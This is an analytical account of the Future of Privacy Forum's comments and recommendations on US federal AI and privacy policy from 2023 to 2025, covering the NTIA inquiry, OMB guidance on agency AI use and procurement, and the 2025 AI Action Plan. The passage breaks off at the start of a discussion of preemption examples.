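# The Future of Privacy Forum and US federal AI policy, 2023–2025

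## The Future of Privacy Forum and the federal AI initiatives of 2023

The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) is a non-profit organisation in Washington that works on privacy, data protection and, increasingly, the governance of artificial intelligence (AI). It dates from 2008, according to Devex's directory entry *Future of Privacy Forum (FPF)*. Its chief executive, Jules Polonetsky, is a former congressional staffer who was also chief privacy officer of the online advertising company DoubleClick. He and Christopher Wolf, the chair of the board, signed the Future of Privacy Forum's *2020 Annual Report* (2021). FPF's staff compare privacy laws across countries, run working groups for corporate privacy officers and file comments with federal agencies. They put their views on AI to the Biden administration from 2023 and to the Trump administration in 2025, after it had revoked Biden's main order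 on AI.

FPF presents itself as an analyst and convener. "We don't lobby," Polonetsky said in an interview with Hendrix (2024), in *The Future of Privacy in the Age of AI*. He said that when lawmakers want to regulate AI, FPF shows them how Europe or Korea did it, what people there like and dislike about the result, and which academic papers are relevant. Anne J. Flanagan, who ran FPF's new Center for AI, added that readers can then decide whether they agree. So FPF usually analyses bills without endorsing or opposing them. It is more open about its policy goals, and has called for a comprehensive federal privacy law and made plain recommendations in its filings.

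### Funding and independence

Companies and foundations pay for this work, and in February 2024 two federal agencies began to contribute as well. The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) sells membership in tiers. A "Guardian" pays $100,000 or more and can consult FPF staff on internal programmes, product reviews and key public policy questions. A seat on the advisory board costs $25,000 on FPF's published scale, and start-ups and non-profits can become supporters for $10,000.

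Critics have objected to this arrangement from the beginning. The day after FPF's launch, the ACLU, a civil liberties organisation, mocked it as a privacy group "funded and led by corporations" that had sold out their own customers' phone records. Bloomberg Law later examined the money that Google and Facebook spend on think tanks. In a passage that the website PogoWasRight reposted, it named FPF among seven non-profits that together received $1.5 million in the 18 months to the end of 2018. That sum covers all seven, so it gives little idea of how much FPF depended on the two companies. Bloomberg Law also described such groups as "ostensibly" independent observers of the privacy debate.

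In a letter from the Senate Commerce Committee (2025), its Republican chairman, Ted Cruz, accused FPF of using grants from the National Science Foundation and the Department of Energy to promote President Biden's AI agenda. Cruz also pointed to an archived press release in which FPF first announced the grants as advancing the White House executive order on AI. After President Trump revoked the order, FPF retitled the announcement to refer to privacy-enhancing technologies and AI. The title change is well documented, but Cruz's claim that FPF meant to hide its past support is an inference. No public reply from FPF to the letter is known.

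The Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) generally answers that it offers all its supporters "independent and objective analysis". Its *Advisory Board* page says that advisers serve in a personal capacity and do not necessarily endorse FPF's positions. Its federal filings carry a similar disclaimer that the opinions in them need not reflect the views of its supporters or advisory board. This protects supporters from having FPF's opinions ascribed to them, but does little to settle the critics' question of whether supporters' money affects those opinions. Answering that question requires looking at what FPF recommended, and to whom.

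### NTIA's inquiry into AI accountability

A federal agency that wants outside advice before it acts can publish a request for comment. It prints its questions and a deadline in the Federal Register, the government's official gazette, and opens a numbered docket on Regulations.gov, where anyone may submit answers and read those of others. The agency considers the answers but need not follow them.

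The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, issued such a request on 13 April 2023. In the Federal Register (2023), NTIA asked which policies would give outsiders reliable evidence that an AI system is legal, effective, ethical and safe. Such evidence is called AI assurance, and NTIA (2023) compared it to the financial audit, which lets investors trust a company's accounts without inspecting its books. The 34 questions covered topics such as the tests a company should run before and after it puts a system to use, the conditions under which a certificate is meaningful, and whether government should require audits or licences. NTIA is not a regulator, as the Center for Growth and Opportunity (2023) noted in its comment, so its report could recommend such measures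 but not impose them.

NTIA received roughly 1,447 comments, about 1,250 from individuals and 175 from organisations, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy* (2024). Of the organisations, 48% represented industry, 37% were advocacy non-profits and 15% did research. The AI company Imbue, which had filed a comment, reviewed them all. Its *Where are the good policy ideas?* reports that companies mostly favoured self-regulation or the narrowest possible rules, while non-profits and academics wanted enforceable legal standards. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2023) asked for risk-based rules that would fill gaps in existing law. EPIC (2023), a privacy group that relies on individual donors, wanted companies to be required to make specific disclosures. Three scholars at the Cordell Institute in St. Louis doubted the premise of the inquiry, arguing that audits and certificates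 might produce unearned trust unless strong consumer and civil rights law backs them.

NTIA's *Artificial Intelligence Accountability Policy Report* (Goodman, 2024), published in March 2024, went some way towards the scholars' view by treating accountability as a chain. Information about a system makes independent evaluation possible, and evaluation matters only if regulators, courts or customers can act on the findings. Three of the report's eight recommendations bear most closely on FPF's work. NTIA wanted agencies to help write guidelines for AI audits and auditors, and to require independent evaluation of high-risk systems where needed, with new legal powers if they lacked them. It also wanted the government to require sound AI risk management from its suppliers, contractors and grantees. Separately, NTIA called for a comprehensive federal privacy law.

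Searches turn up no comment from FPF in this docket, NTIA-2023-0005, so its answers to the 34 questions, if any, are unknown. It addressed some of the same topics elsewhere that year.

The closest thing is a letter the Future of Privacy Forum (2023) sent to NTIA on 6 March 2023, five weeks before the accountability notice, in response to an earlier request on privacy, equity and civil rights. FPF asked NTIA to support a federal privacy law that would limit data collection and protect civil rights where automated decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. It wanted executive agencies to adopt a common approach to privacy, AI and civil rights, both in their guidance to companies and in their own technology purchases. Its third recommendation was early and meaningful consultation with marginalised groups. FPF also said that agencies using personal data for important automated decisions,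 in housing or lending for example, should have those processes rigorously evaluated, "including through external auditing and testing where appropriate". It cited the Justice Department's fair housing testing programme as a precedent.

The Forum's positions overlap considerably with NTIA's later report, especially on a privacy law and procurement. This is weak evidence of influence, because more than 90% of the organisations that commented on accountability raised data protection, and Biden had already asked Congress for a privacy law.

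### The workplace best practices of September 2023

The Future of Privacy Forum's (FPF) most detailed treatment of AI accountability in 2023 was its guidance for companies on AI in hiring and employment. FPF drew it up with ADP, Indeed, LinkedIn and Workday, all of which develop software for that market. Workday described the guidance as the product of a yearlong partnership.

The Future of Privacy Forum's *Best Practices for AI and Workplace Assessment Technologies* (2023) applies to tools with "consequential impacts", meaning a legal, decisive or similarly significant effect on someone's recruitment, hiring, promotion or dismissal. FPF and its partners divided the duties between the developer, which builds the tool, and the deployer, which uses it on people. For example, a software firm that sells a program for ranking applicants is a developer, and a supermarket chain that uses the program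 is a deployer. Choosing among the settings on offer does not by itself make the chain a developer.

Developers should test their tools for unintended bias by race, gender, disability, age and several other characteristics. Deployers should find out how the developer tested the tool and whether their own use of it adds new risks. The usual method is disparate impact testing, which compares how often different groups pass a selection process. Under the four-fifths rule that federal enforcement agencies apply, a pass rate below 80% of the best-performing group's rate generally counts as evidence of adverse impact. If 50% of male applicants pass, for example, the threshold for women is 40%. FPF treated this rule as a minimum. It also conceded that the method is not standard for disability or sexual orientation, and that the tests require sensitive personal data, which companies are supposed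 to use sparingly under privacy law.

Applicants and employees should know that they are dealing with an AI tool, what it is for, how its developer trained it, how it fits into the decision, where their data goes and what alternatives they have. No one should use a tool secretly or claim that it is "bias-free". Companies should exercise "extreme caution" with tools that infer emotions or analyse faces and voices, and anyone offering such a tool should publish a summary of the evidence that it works and is fair. People should remain accountable for the outcome, and both developers and deployers should carry out impact assessments.

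The list is fairly demanding, but the guidance is voluntary and many of the duties apply only "when feasible" or "to the best of their ability". FPF and its partners also noted an exception for recommendations and search results, where alternative review procedures may be impracticable. These are a large part of what job sites like Indeed and LinkedIn provide.

The list omits outside audits. FPF explained in an endnote that auditors had neither agreed technical standards to audit against nor widely accepted professional rules to follow, and that later editions might include third-party audits once both existed. The argument is reasonable and does not strictly contradict the March letter, which concerned government agencies and added "where appropriate". Still, a critic of FPF's funding could fairly say that FPF dropped its call for external audits when it wrote jointly with the firms that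 would have undergone them. ADP, one of the four firms, had told NTIA that self-regulation or soft law was the best approach in the near term. NTIA saw the same shortage of standards but concluded that government should help create them and require independent evaluation of the riskiest systems.

Against the critic, FPF was asking in the same year for a federal statute with civil rights protections, which goes well beyond self-regulation. It has since strengthened its position on audits too. In August 2026 the Future of Privacy Forum (2026) updated the guidance for generative AI and for agents that carry out tasks on their own, this time with Dayforce, LinkedIn, UKG, Workday and Beamery. In FPF's announcement, *FPF and Leading Companies Release Risk Assessment Framework and Updated Best Practices*, Stacey Gray of FPF said that auditing, red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail)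 and monitoring after release are "no longer optional". Gray did not specify whether the auditors should come from outside the company.

### Executive Order 14110

Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023. An executive order is an instruction from the president to the executive branch. A president can use one to tell departments what to buy, study or write, but not to place new duties on private firms unless Congress has already granted that power in a statute. Biden relied on the Defense Production Act of 1950 to make developers of the most powerful models report on their safety tests. The order's reach within government was also limited, because its definition of "agency", in the Federal Register's *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), excludes the independent regulators, including the Federal Trade Commission, which does most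 of the federal enforcement on consumer privacy.

Biden justified the privacy provisions by arguing that AI makes it easier to extract, link and infer sensitive facts about people, and to re-identify them in data stripped of their names. He therefore directed agencies to collect, use and keep data lawfully and securely, with privacy-enhancing technologies where appropriate. One of these is differential privacy, a mathematical guarantee that lets an agency publish facts about a group while limiting what anyone can learn about a single member. Biden also told the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that sets rules for how agencies operate, to examine the personal data that agencies buy from commercial brokers. He directed the National Science Foundation to fund a research network on privacy-enhancing technologies, and FPF won a grant for such a network four months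 later.

The order directed OMB to write rules for agencies' own use of AI and then ensure that their AI contracts followed those rules. OMB requested public comment on draft rules in November 2023 and on the contracts in March 2024. In the order, Biden also warned against undue workplace surveillance and directed the Labor Department to draw up principles for employers, which became *Artificial Intelligence and Worker Well-being*.

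FPF responded the same day with a one-paragraph statement. *FPF Statement on Biden-Harris AI Executive Order* (Future of Privacy Forum, 2023) called the plan "incredibly comprehensive" and predicted that "the influence on the private sector will be profound", although the order focused on government's own use of AI. The first reason it gave was the requirements for government vendors, followed by the provisions on worker surveillance, education and housing, the standards for risk assessment and bias, and the investment in privacy-enhancing technologies.

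FPF did not explain how the vendor requirements would spread, but a firm that must document and test its software for a federal customer has little reason to maintain a second, undocumented version for everyone else. Goodman expected the same of NTIA's proposal on contractors, whose practices could speed up adoption across the economy. Because the requirements apply to firms that sell to government, a company that sells screening software only to private employers would be affected late or never. The effect also lasts only as long as the contract terms do, and a later president can revoke an order unilaterally, as Trump did in January 2025.

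A statute would have neither weakness, which may be part of why FPF ended its paragraph with Congress, describing bipartisan privacy legislation as "the most important precursor for protections for AI that impact vulnerable populations". FPF's reasons have to be inferred from its other statements. In the March letter it had argued that existing federal privacy laws each cover one sector and leave gaps between them, and that civil rights law has struggled to keep pace with automated decisions about jobs and housing. Polonetsky also told Hendrix that, because developers train AI on data scraped from the web, lawmakers cannot sensibly decide whether a company may collect personal information that way for AI until they decide whether it may do so at all. Europe already had a general data protection law when it wrote its AI Act, but it built the Act alongside that law instead of on top of it,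 which in Polonetsky's account left regulators unsure where their roles begin and end.

The argument is strongest for the cases FPF named, where a system uses personal data to make decisions about people. It is much weaker for other dangers Biden listed, such as help with biological weapons or cyberattacks, because a privacy law would do little to address them. Flanagan allowed for this in the same interview, saying that data protection covers AI's effects on the person "largely, maybe not completely", and that the risk of the technology itself is a further question.

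Polonetsky returned to the theme after Biden's State of the Union address in March 2024. In the Future of Privacy Forum's *FPF Statement on President Biden’s 2024 State of the Union Address* (2024), he commended the administration for recognising both the promise and the risks of AI, and welcomed Biden's renewed commitment to children's privacy online. He said that a general federal statute would deal with several of the most urgent risks AI poses to privacy, among them the bulk use of sensitive data. This claim is more modest than his October one, and easier to defend. By July Congress had a draft, the American Privacy Rights Act, and Polonetsky was optimistic about its progress. But its drafters had removed the civil rights language, which FPF had asked NTIA to support in March 2023, and he told Hendrix he hoped it would be restored.

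## Advice to the White House budget office on agencies' use of AI, 2024

In April 2024 the Future of Privacy Forum (FPF) responded to two of the requests for comment that the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued under Executive Order 14110, one on privacy impact assessments and the other on procurement.

OMB had already settled its main rules on agencies' use of AI when FPF sent its two letters. It took comments on a draft until 5 December 2023, according to OMB's *Guidance on Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use* (2024), and issued the final memorandum, M-24-10, on 28 March 2024, four days before FPF's first letter. That letter cites the memorandum in a footnote. OMB could not have been responding to either letter in M-24-10, so the letters are better compared with the documents it issued later.

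### Two older privacy laws

Both letters are based on laws that Congress passed long before agencies bought AI. *OMB Action Needed to Address Privacy-Related Gaps in Federal Guidance* (2026), an audit by Congress's Government Accountability Office, summarises them. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires an agency to write a privacy impact assessment before it develops or buys technology that handles identifiable personal information. The assessment explains how the system collects, stores, shares and manages that information. Agencies generally have to publish it, so outsiders can also learn from it that the system exists.

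The Privacy Act of 1974 limits what agencies may collect, use and disclose about people, and lets people see and correct their records. It applies to a "system of records", meaning a collection, such as a benefits file, from which an agency retrieves information by a person's name or another identifier. The Act is awkward to apply to AI partly because a set of training data may not fit that definition, since nobody needs to look up its entries by name.

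OMB's guidance on privacy impact assessments dates mainly from 2003. On 30 January 2024, OMB asked in the Federal Register how to update it. FPF said it was responding to the questions on AI, personal data that agencies buy from commercial sources, and other emerging technology. OMB also asked how to avoid duplication between privacy assessments and the new AI impact assessments it had proposed in its draft memorandum. FPF did not list that question among those it was answering, but much of its letter is about it.

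### The letter on privacy impact assessments

In its letter of 1 April, the Future of Privacy Forum (2024) asked OMB to widen the assessment to cover every risk from processing personal data, including algorithmic discrimination. FPF grouped the possible harms of automated decisions into lost opportunities, economic loss, social detriment and loss of liberty. It wanted OMB to specifically require agencies to analyse the risks to groups protected by US discrimination law. It argued that commercial data such as credit reports and lending histories contain errors and biases that disproportionately affect people of color and people with low incomes, and that a system trained on such data can carry the errors into decisions about them.

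FPF also asked OMB to coordinate this wider assessment with any separate assessment of AI. FPF accepted that AI raises problems that a privacy review would miss, such as environmental damage, copyright infringement and lost jobs, and that these might need their own review. But it did not want agencies to do the same analysis twice, or to carry out a comprehensive AI risk assessment for low-risk uses of data.

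The model for this came from Europe. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation, an organisation planning risky processing of personal data must first write a data protection impact assessment. In it, the organisation describes the processing, assesses whether it is necessary and proportionate, and sets out how to manage the risks to people's rights and freedoms. The EU AI Act, which the European Parliament had adopted less than three weeks before FPF wrote, adds a fundamental rights impact assessment. Public authorities, and some private companies that provide public services, must complete one when they deploy a high-risk AI system. It covers the people likely to be affected, the specific harms they face, the arrangements for human oversight and the steps to take if the harms occur.

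Under Article 27(4) of the EU AI Act, if a data protection assessment already meets one of the obligations of the fundamental rights assessment, the rights assessment only has to complement it. FPF recommended the same arrangement for the United States. An agency's AI assessment would incorporate its existing privacy impact assessment by reference and leave out whatever that had already covered, provided the agency had updated the privacy assessment to reflect the AI tool. FPF added that agencies might need formal links between their privacy offices and the new Chief AI Officers.

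The arrangement saves work, but it depends on the quality of the first document. The European data protection assessment starts from rights and freedoms in general, which gives a rights assessment something substantial to build on, whereas the American privacy assessment started from the handling of information. FPF's first two requests therefore only work together, because if OMB had adopted the rule against repetition without also widening the privacy assessment, an agency could have pointed to a thin paragraph on bias in its privacy assessment and left the subject out of its AI assessment.

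Finally, FPF asked that the assessment distinguish between a tool's developer and its deployer, because the developer knows how it trained the tool and where the tool tends to fail, while the deployer knows who will be subject to it and how a wrong answer will affect them. As an example, FPF reproduced the disclosure lists from its 2023 workplace best practices. Developers would tell deployers what the tool is for, what it is not for, its known limits, how they trained it, and whether it uses the deployer's data for further training. Deployers would then inform the people affected.

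FPF did not mention in either of its April letters that it had drawn up those lists with four companies that sell such tools. The lists are not especially lenient toward vendors, who would have to disclose known limits. But on the important issue of discriminatory bias, they call for a developer to disclose only whether it assessed the tool, and don't mention the results.

### A different diagnosis from EPIC

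The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC) answered the same request on the same day. Its *Comments of the Electronic Privacy Information Center* (2024) said the main problem was that agencies do not carry out the assessments they are already required to do. EPIC had spent a decade suing for these assessments, but courts had generally ruled that it lacked standing to compel an agency to write one. It reported that Immigration and Customs Enforcement waited nearly 20 years to assess a programme that tracks immigrants with ankle monitors and phone apps, arguing that an assessment of another system covered it. EPIC also cited a GAO survey in which only 6 of 24 agencies said they always began assessments early enough to affect a system's design.

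EPIC asked for firmer rules. It said agencies should not be able to turn on a system until the assessment is complete, and should name the vendors behind purchased data and surveillance technology, because accuracy and security vary widely between vendors. It also wanted OMB to run a single searchable database of the assessments. Finally, it said every purchase or use of AI should require an assessment, arguing that a system trained on personal data brings that data with it, so buying the system amounts to a new collection of data.

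FPF and EPIC both regarded biased decisions as a matter for privacy assessments, and both wanted OMB to use its existing powers. FPF was concerned about duplicated effort, while EPIC was concerned about missing assessments. EPIC also discussed at length agencies' purchases of data from brokers, which it described as a way around the Fourth Amendment's warrant requirement. FPF listed the question of purchased data among those it was answering but made no recommendation on when a purchase should require an assessment.

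EPIC had the better evidence on how agencies behave. Its own examples are a selection of the worst cases, but the GAO survey is not. The survey weakens FPF's plan in particular, because an AI assessment cannot incorporate a privacy assessment that nobody has written. FPF had a fair point about low-risk uses, though. EPIC's rule would apply to every AI purchase, including software that predicts when a water pump will fail, and officials who already treat the assessments as a formality might not take them any more seriously if they had many more to complete.

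### The letter on procurement

The Future of Privacy Forum (2024) wrote to OMB again on 29 April, this time about how agencies buy AI. As in its statement on the executive order, it argued that rules for federal vendors could shape AI beyond the public sector. It wrote that these rules could become "potent drivers for privacy, transparency, and equitable outcomes".

FPF refined what it had written about contracts four weeks earlier. It still wanted duties to follow the roles of developer and deployer and to be proportionate to risk. But it now warned that many vendors are not the true developers of what they sell, because they build on other companies' models, and that an agency that adapts a tool could also be counted as a developer. FPF therefore advised agencies not to rely solely on the two labels, and to state in each contract what each named party must do about transparency, testing,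 evaluation and impact assessment. The agency could not leave all of this to the vendor, since somebody has to judge whether the tool suits the particular setting. FPF also suggested a formal channel for reporting faults to the vendor, as customers of cloud software already have.

FPF's second recommendation was a "fitness test" to ensure that an AI system meets the Privacy Act's standards before an agency buys it. The Act allows an agency to keep only personal information that is relevant and necessary to its legal purposes. Records used to make a determination about someone must be accurate, relevant, timely and complete. FPF thought this rule clearly applied whenever an AI tool contributed to such a determination. It did not explain what the test would involve, who would run it or what should happen to a system that passed only part of it.

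The Privacy Act lets people correct records about themselves, but FPF acknowledged that it is "not obvious" how an agency could effectively delete someone's inaccurate information from a data set already used to train a tool still in operation. Training adjusts the numbers inside a model a little for each example, and erasing an example from the data set afterward does not undo those adjustments. The agency could have the model retrained without the record, but this may be expensive, and the agency may have no power to order it if the model belongs to another company. FPF offered no solution. A fitness test could at least require vendors to explain how they would handle such a request, though FPF did not propose this.

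In its last recommendation, FPF asked OMB to require agencies to analyse the risks that a system poses to marginalised groups, especially in decisions about housing, employment, education, credit and the administration of justice. It noted that personal data can enter a system at any stage. A developer's check for bias may be necessary, but it cannot rule out bias that appears only after an agency adds its own data.

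### An illustration: a benefits tool built on another firm's model

Suppose that a federal agency wants help in deciding who qualifies for a disability payment. It buys a screening tool from a vendor, which built the tool by adapting a language model made by a third company. The tool reads each application and recommends approval, refusal or a closer look by a caseworker. The case is invented, and FPF did not work through one like it, but its advice implies roughly this division of duties:

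| Party | Tests | Discloses | Assesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model company | The general model, for known faults and biases | To the vendor: how it trained the model, its limits and unsuitable uses | Risks of the model in general |
| Vendor | The finished tool, on sample applications | To the agency: the tool's purpose and limits, its training data, and what it knows of the underlying model | Risks its adaptation adds |
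| Agency | The tool on its own past cases, before and during use | To applicants: that it uses AI, how the tool affects the decision, and what alternatives they have | Privacy and discrimination risks for its own applicants, and fitness under the Privacy Act |

The agency sees the vendor as a developer, but the model company sees it as a deployer. If a contract assigned duties only to "the developer", each firm could therefore say the other was responsible.

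The tool might agree with experienced caseworkers on 95% of the vendor's sample applications. But when the agency tries it on 1,000 of its own old cases, agreement might fall to 80% for people with irregular earnings, who were rare in the vendor's sample. Only the agency could easily find this, because it holds the files. It may still need the vendor to fix the fault, and the vendor may need the model company's help. Because the agency has no contract with the model company, it can only make the vendor promise to obtain the necessary information and help, and the vendor may lack the bargaining power to get them.

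The deletion problem also arises here. If an applicant's file contains the wrong income, the agency can correct the file and run the application again. But if the vendor also used that file to train the tool, correcting it does not change what the tool has already learned.

### What OMB required in 2024

OMB's March 2024 memorandum, *Advancing Governance, Innovation, and Risk Management for Agency Use of Artificial Intelligence*, set minimum practices for AI that affects people's rights or safety. Agencies had until 1 December 2024 to follow them or stop using the system. They could request an extension of up to a year, and their Chief AI Officers could waive individual requirements. Before using such a system, an agency had to write an AI impact assessment covering the system's purpose, risks and data quality, and test the system in realistic conditions. Officials not directly involved in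 developing the system then had to review the results.

OMB set additional requirements for AI that affected people's rights. Agencies had to look for significant differences in performance between demographic groups, and for data that might act as a proxy for characteristics such as race. If they could not adequately reduce a risk of unlawful discrimination, they had to stop using the AI for decisions, as far as the law allowed. They also had to consult affected communities, tell people about adverse decisions and, where practicable, offer human review and a way to opt out. FPF's April letters did not ask for a right of appeal.

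OMB had thus already required much of the discrimination analysis that FPF wanted, but in the AI impact assessment rather than the privacy assessment. On duplication, OMB told officials to use existing mechanisms wherever possible. Its minimum practices have no equivalent of Article 27(4) that would let an agency leave out of one assessment what it had covered in the other.

OMB's procurement memorandum, M-24-18, *Advancing the Responsible Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2024), came after both letters. OMB dated it 24 September and released it on 3 October, when the White House published *OMB Issues Guidance to Advance the Responsible Acquisition of AI in Government* (2024). OMB divided duties much as FPF had recommended. It noted that the information an agency needs may depend on whether the vendor is a developer or a deployer. For AI affecting rights or safety, contracts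 had to detail the tests the vendor was responsible for and how often it must run them. A vendor could do the monitoring where it was best placed to, but the agency had to oversee it. In its own independent evaluations, the agency had to use data it had chosen itself and, where practicable, kept from the vendor.

In some respects OMB went further than FPF. Where appropriate, contracts had to require vendors to hand over the *results* of tests for discrimination, or equivalent evaluations by third parties. Agencies had to seek terms requiring vendors to report serious AI incidents within 72 hours or on a timescale suited to their severity. Contracts could not stop an agency from disclosing how it tested a system and what it found. OMB was more cautious about products built on another company's model. Agencies had to consider requesting information about the models inside a product, but only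 "to the extent it is available to the vendor". In the benefits example, the agency would get only what the model company had chosen to share with the vendor.

OMB did not adopt a fitness test by that name, but it required agencies to involve their privacy officials before inviting bids and to equip those officials to ensure that AI contracts complied with privacy law. This could serve much the same purpose, and it has the advantage of naming who is responsible. OMB's provisions on privacy and data management give no method for removing a person's data from a trained model. However, they advise agencies to prohibit vendors from using agency data to train commercial AI without consent, which would make such removal unnecessary in some cases.

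The overlap does not show that FPF persuaded OMB. Before FPF wrote either letter, OMB had already recommended in M-24-10 that agencies obtain documentation of a product's limits and the sources of its training data, and that they test vendors' claims about the product in the setting where they meant to use it. OMB had also promised further measures to bring contracts into line with those rules.

### The replacements of April 2025

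The procurement rules had little time to take effect. Agencies had to bring existing contracts for AI affecting rights or safety into compliance by 1 December 2024. The rules began to apply to other AI contracts in late March 2025, 180 days after the memorandum. Less than two weeks later, on 3 April, OMB replaced both memoranda under President Trump's Executive Order 14179 (Hunton, *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*). In the White House announcement (2025), Greg Barbaccia of the Office of the Federal Chief Information Officer blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy and outdated procurement processes" for agencies' slow adoption of AI.

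In 2025, the new administration's OMB replaced M-24-10 with M-25-21, *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, which kept part of the earlier structure. Agencies must still have a Chief AI Officer and follow risk management practices, now for "high-impact" AI, according to the summary *Memo 25-21* in AGORA, a database of AI policies. The Federation of American Scientists' *Emerging Technology* describes the memorandum as similar to its predecessor in some elements but more flexible, leaving more to each agency.

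M-25-22 covers procurement and applies to solicitations issued after 1 October 2025. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies should decide at the outset whether a purchase involves high-impact AI and, if so, apply suitable testing, oversight and disclosure requirements throughout. This preserves FPF's general idea that duties should depend on risk and continue for the life of a contract. How much it protects a benefits applicant will depend heavily on the terms each agency writes.

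OMB appears never to have completed the revision of privacy impact assessments that prompted FPF's first letter. The Federal Privacy Council's *OMB Guidance Overview*, which runs to November 2025, still lists the 2003 memorandum and shows no new guidance devoted to the assessments since the 2024 request. The council invites readers to report omissions, so the list may be incomplete, but GAO's audit supports the same conclusion. GAO compared OMB's guidance, including both 2025 memoranda, with ten privacy challenges that a panel of experts had identified. As of January 2026, the guidance fully addressed only two of them, the need for skilled staff and the ability to expand AI systems with privacy protections in place. It also did not specify the known privacy risks that agencies should consider.

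GAO recommended that OMB issue new guidance to fill the gaps. One subject listed in MeriTalk's *OMB AI Guidance Needs Stronger Privacy Focus, GAO Says* is adding AI-specific considerations to privacy impact assessments. FPF and EPIC had both requested this addition two years earlier. OMB offered no comment on GAO's draft.

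## Advice on the AI Action Plan, and what the plan adopted, 2025

President Trump revoked Biden's Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025). *What to Know About the New Trump Administration Executive Order*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, distinguishes the revocation from the new order, which gave the president's advisers on science, AI and national security 180 days to write an action plan to replace Biden's policy. They also had to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that might obstruct the new policy. Trump defined that policy as sustaining America's "global AI dominance" for the sake of human flourishing, economic competitiveness and national security, without mentioning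 privacy or civil rights.

The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) asked for public comment on the plan on 6 February. In the request, reproduced in CAIDP's *Request for Information*, OSTP asked for the "highest priority policy actions" on any relevant subject and gave examples ranging from computer chips to data privacy. It received about 10,000 comments, according to *AI in every home*, an analysis by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals.

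### The letter of 14 March 2025

The Future of Privacy Forum (2025) sent OSTP an eight-page letter with four recommendations. It asked the administration to support a comprehensive consumer privacy law, to give that law "balanced" preemption over state laws, to promote industry-led AI standards, and to invest in privacy-enhancing technologies. Stacey Gray signed the letter with Gabriela Zanfir-Fortuna, FPF's vice president for global privacy.

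FPF had been asking for a federal privacy law for years. In 2025 it also questioned the alternative, a law on AI as such. It was "not convinced" that regulating AI broadly is always effective, because the category is "quickly becoming equivalent to 'most technology'". A spam filter, a chatbot and a program that scores loan applications can all count as AI, and it is hard to think of one rule that would suit all three. By contrast, Congress and the states have regulated the use of personal data for decades, and FPF argued that the traditional safeguards of privacy law already apply when an AI system handles it.

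This is a good objection to a law that covers everything called AI, but few serious proposals do. Colorado's AI Act of 2024, for example, concerns high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. FPF did not explain why a category defined by the kind of decision involved would be unworkable, and its own workplace guidance uses such a category.

FPF wrote that, without a federal law, states were passing privacy laws and increasingly using them to deal with AI. Attorneys general in several states had also published guidance on how older consumer protection and civil rights laws apply to AI. FPF feared that companies would get different answers in different states to some basic questions. Can a social media platform train a model on its users' data without their consent? When does training data count as de-identified? What fairness or transparency should the law require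 when AI is used in a decision to refuse someone medical treatment, a loan or a college place? What safeguards should apply when employers use AI to evaluate or penalise workers?

FPF said that most such questions concern the organisations that use models rather than the developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which others build. That is plausible for the questions about loans and workers, but much less so for the two about training data, which a foundation model developer has to answer before anyone else.

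### Where privacy rules and AI training conflict

FPF also admitted that some principles of privacy law "will be at odds with" important parts of AI development. Data minimisation means collecting no more personal data than a purpose requires, and purpose limitation means not reusing that data for something else. A company that stores family photographs for customers to view would break purpose limitation if it used them to train an image generator. Scraping the public web fits badly with both principles, since the scraper gathers as much data as possible from people who posted it for other reasons.

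FPF wanted a federal law to include practical ways to clarify or update its requirements as technology changed. It also suggested that lawmakers consider limited exemptions, safe harbours (which protect companies from enforcement if they meet set conditions) and regulatory sandboxes (in which companies test products under supervision with some rules relaxed).

FPF was candid about the conflict, which any workable statute would have to address. But it did not say which uses should be exempt, or what companies should have to do for people in return. A narrow exemption for research on de-identified records would weaken people's protection only slightly, while one for all AI training could remove it in the cases that prompted the debate. EPIC (2025) took nearly the opposite position a few weeks later, when it urged a House privacy working group to put data minimisation at the centre of any bill.

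### How much state law should a federal law replace?

Under the US Constitution, federal law overrides any state law that directly conflicts with it. Beyond that, Congress chooses how much state law to displace. *Preemption in US Federal Privacy Laws*, FPF's 2021 survey of 12 federal privacy laws passed between 1968 and 2003, concluded that preemption "is not binary". It suggested that Congress had weighed factors such as whether the country agreed on which practices were harmful and whether the business and the data were local or national.

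Its best example compares spam with telemarketing. Congress displaced most state law on commercial email but left states considerable freedom to regulate sales calls. A sender cannot easily apply 50 different rules to email, because an address does not show where its owner lives. In 1991, when Congress wrote the telemarketing law, a home telephone number did show the owner's state.

FPF applied the same reasoning to AI in 2025. Personal data used to mean mostly named records, but now includes IP addresses, device identifiers and signals from connected products, and most business use of it crosses state lines. FPF said this often makes it "challenging if not impossible" to follow differing local standards, or to adapt an AI system to one state's rules after the fact. Suppose one state requires consent before a company trains a model on customer records and another does not. The company would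 have to identify customers in the first state and remove their records before training. If it found some of those records after training, it might have to retrain the model.

"Impossible" seems too strong for ordinary privacy rights, since large companies already comply with many different state privacy laws. The argument about training is better, because a company usually trains one model for the whole country.

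FPF wanted a strong federal framework to replace "omnibus" state laws on privacy and AI. About 20 states had passed omnibus privacy laws, which cover many sectors under one set of rules. FPF said the federal law must set uniform rules for most uses of personal data rather than add another layer of compliance for companies. It also argued that, with California and Colorado "effectively shaping global policy", the United States had no national standard to urge on the European Union.

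FPF then warned against going too far, because "personal data" and "artificial intelligence" now describe so much of business that a loosely worded clause could cancel laws nobody meant to touch. It named three dangers:

- Companies could gain blanket immunity from general law, such as product liability, negligence, civil rights and contract law.
- Hundreds of narrow protections could disappear, including those on library records, audio surveillance, AI-generated robocalls and intimate images published without consent. FPF wanted these to stand unless federal law offered comparable protection.
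- Congress could disrupt long-standing state rules on health and financial data, on which people rely and in which companies have invested heavily.

Finally, FPF would leave the physical use and local governance of a technology to the states, but not the design of data flows. States could, for instance, ban facial recognition in shops, and they should oversee AI in state government, policing and classrooms.

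Four laws show how the test works:

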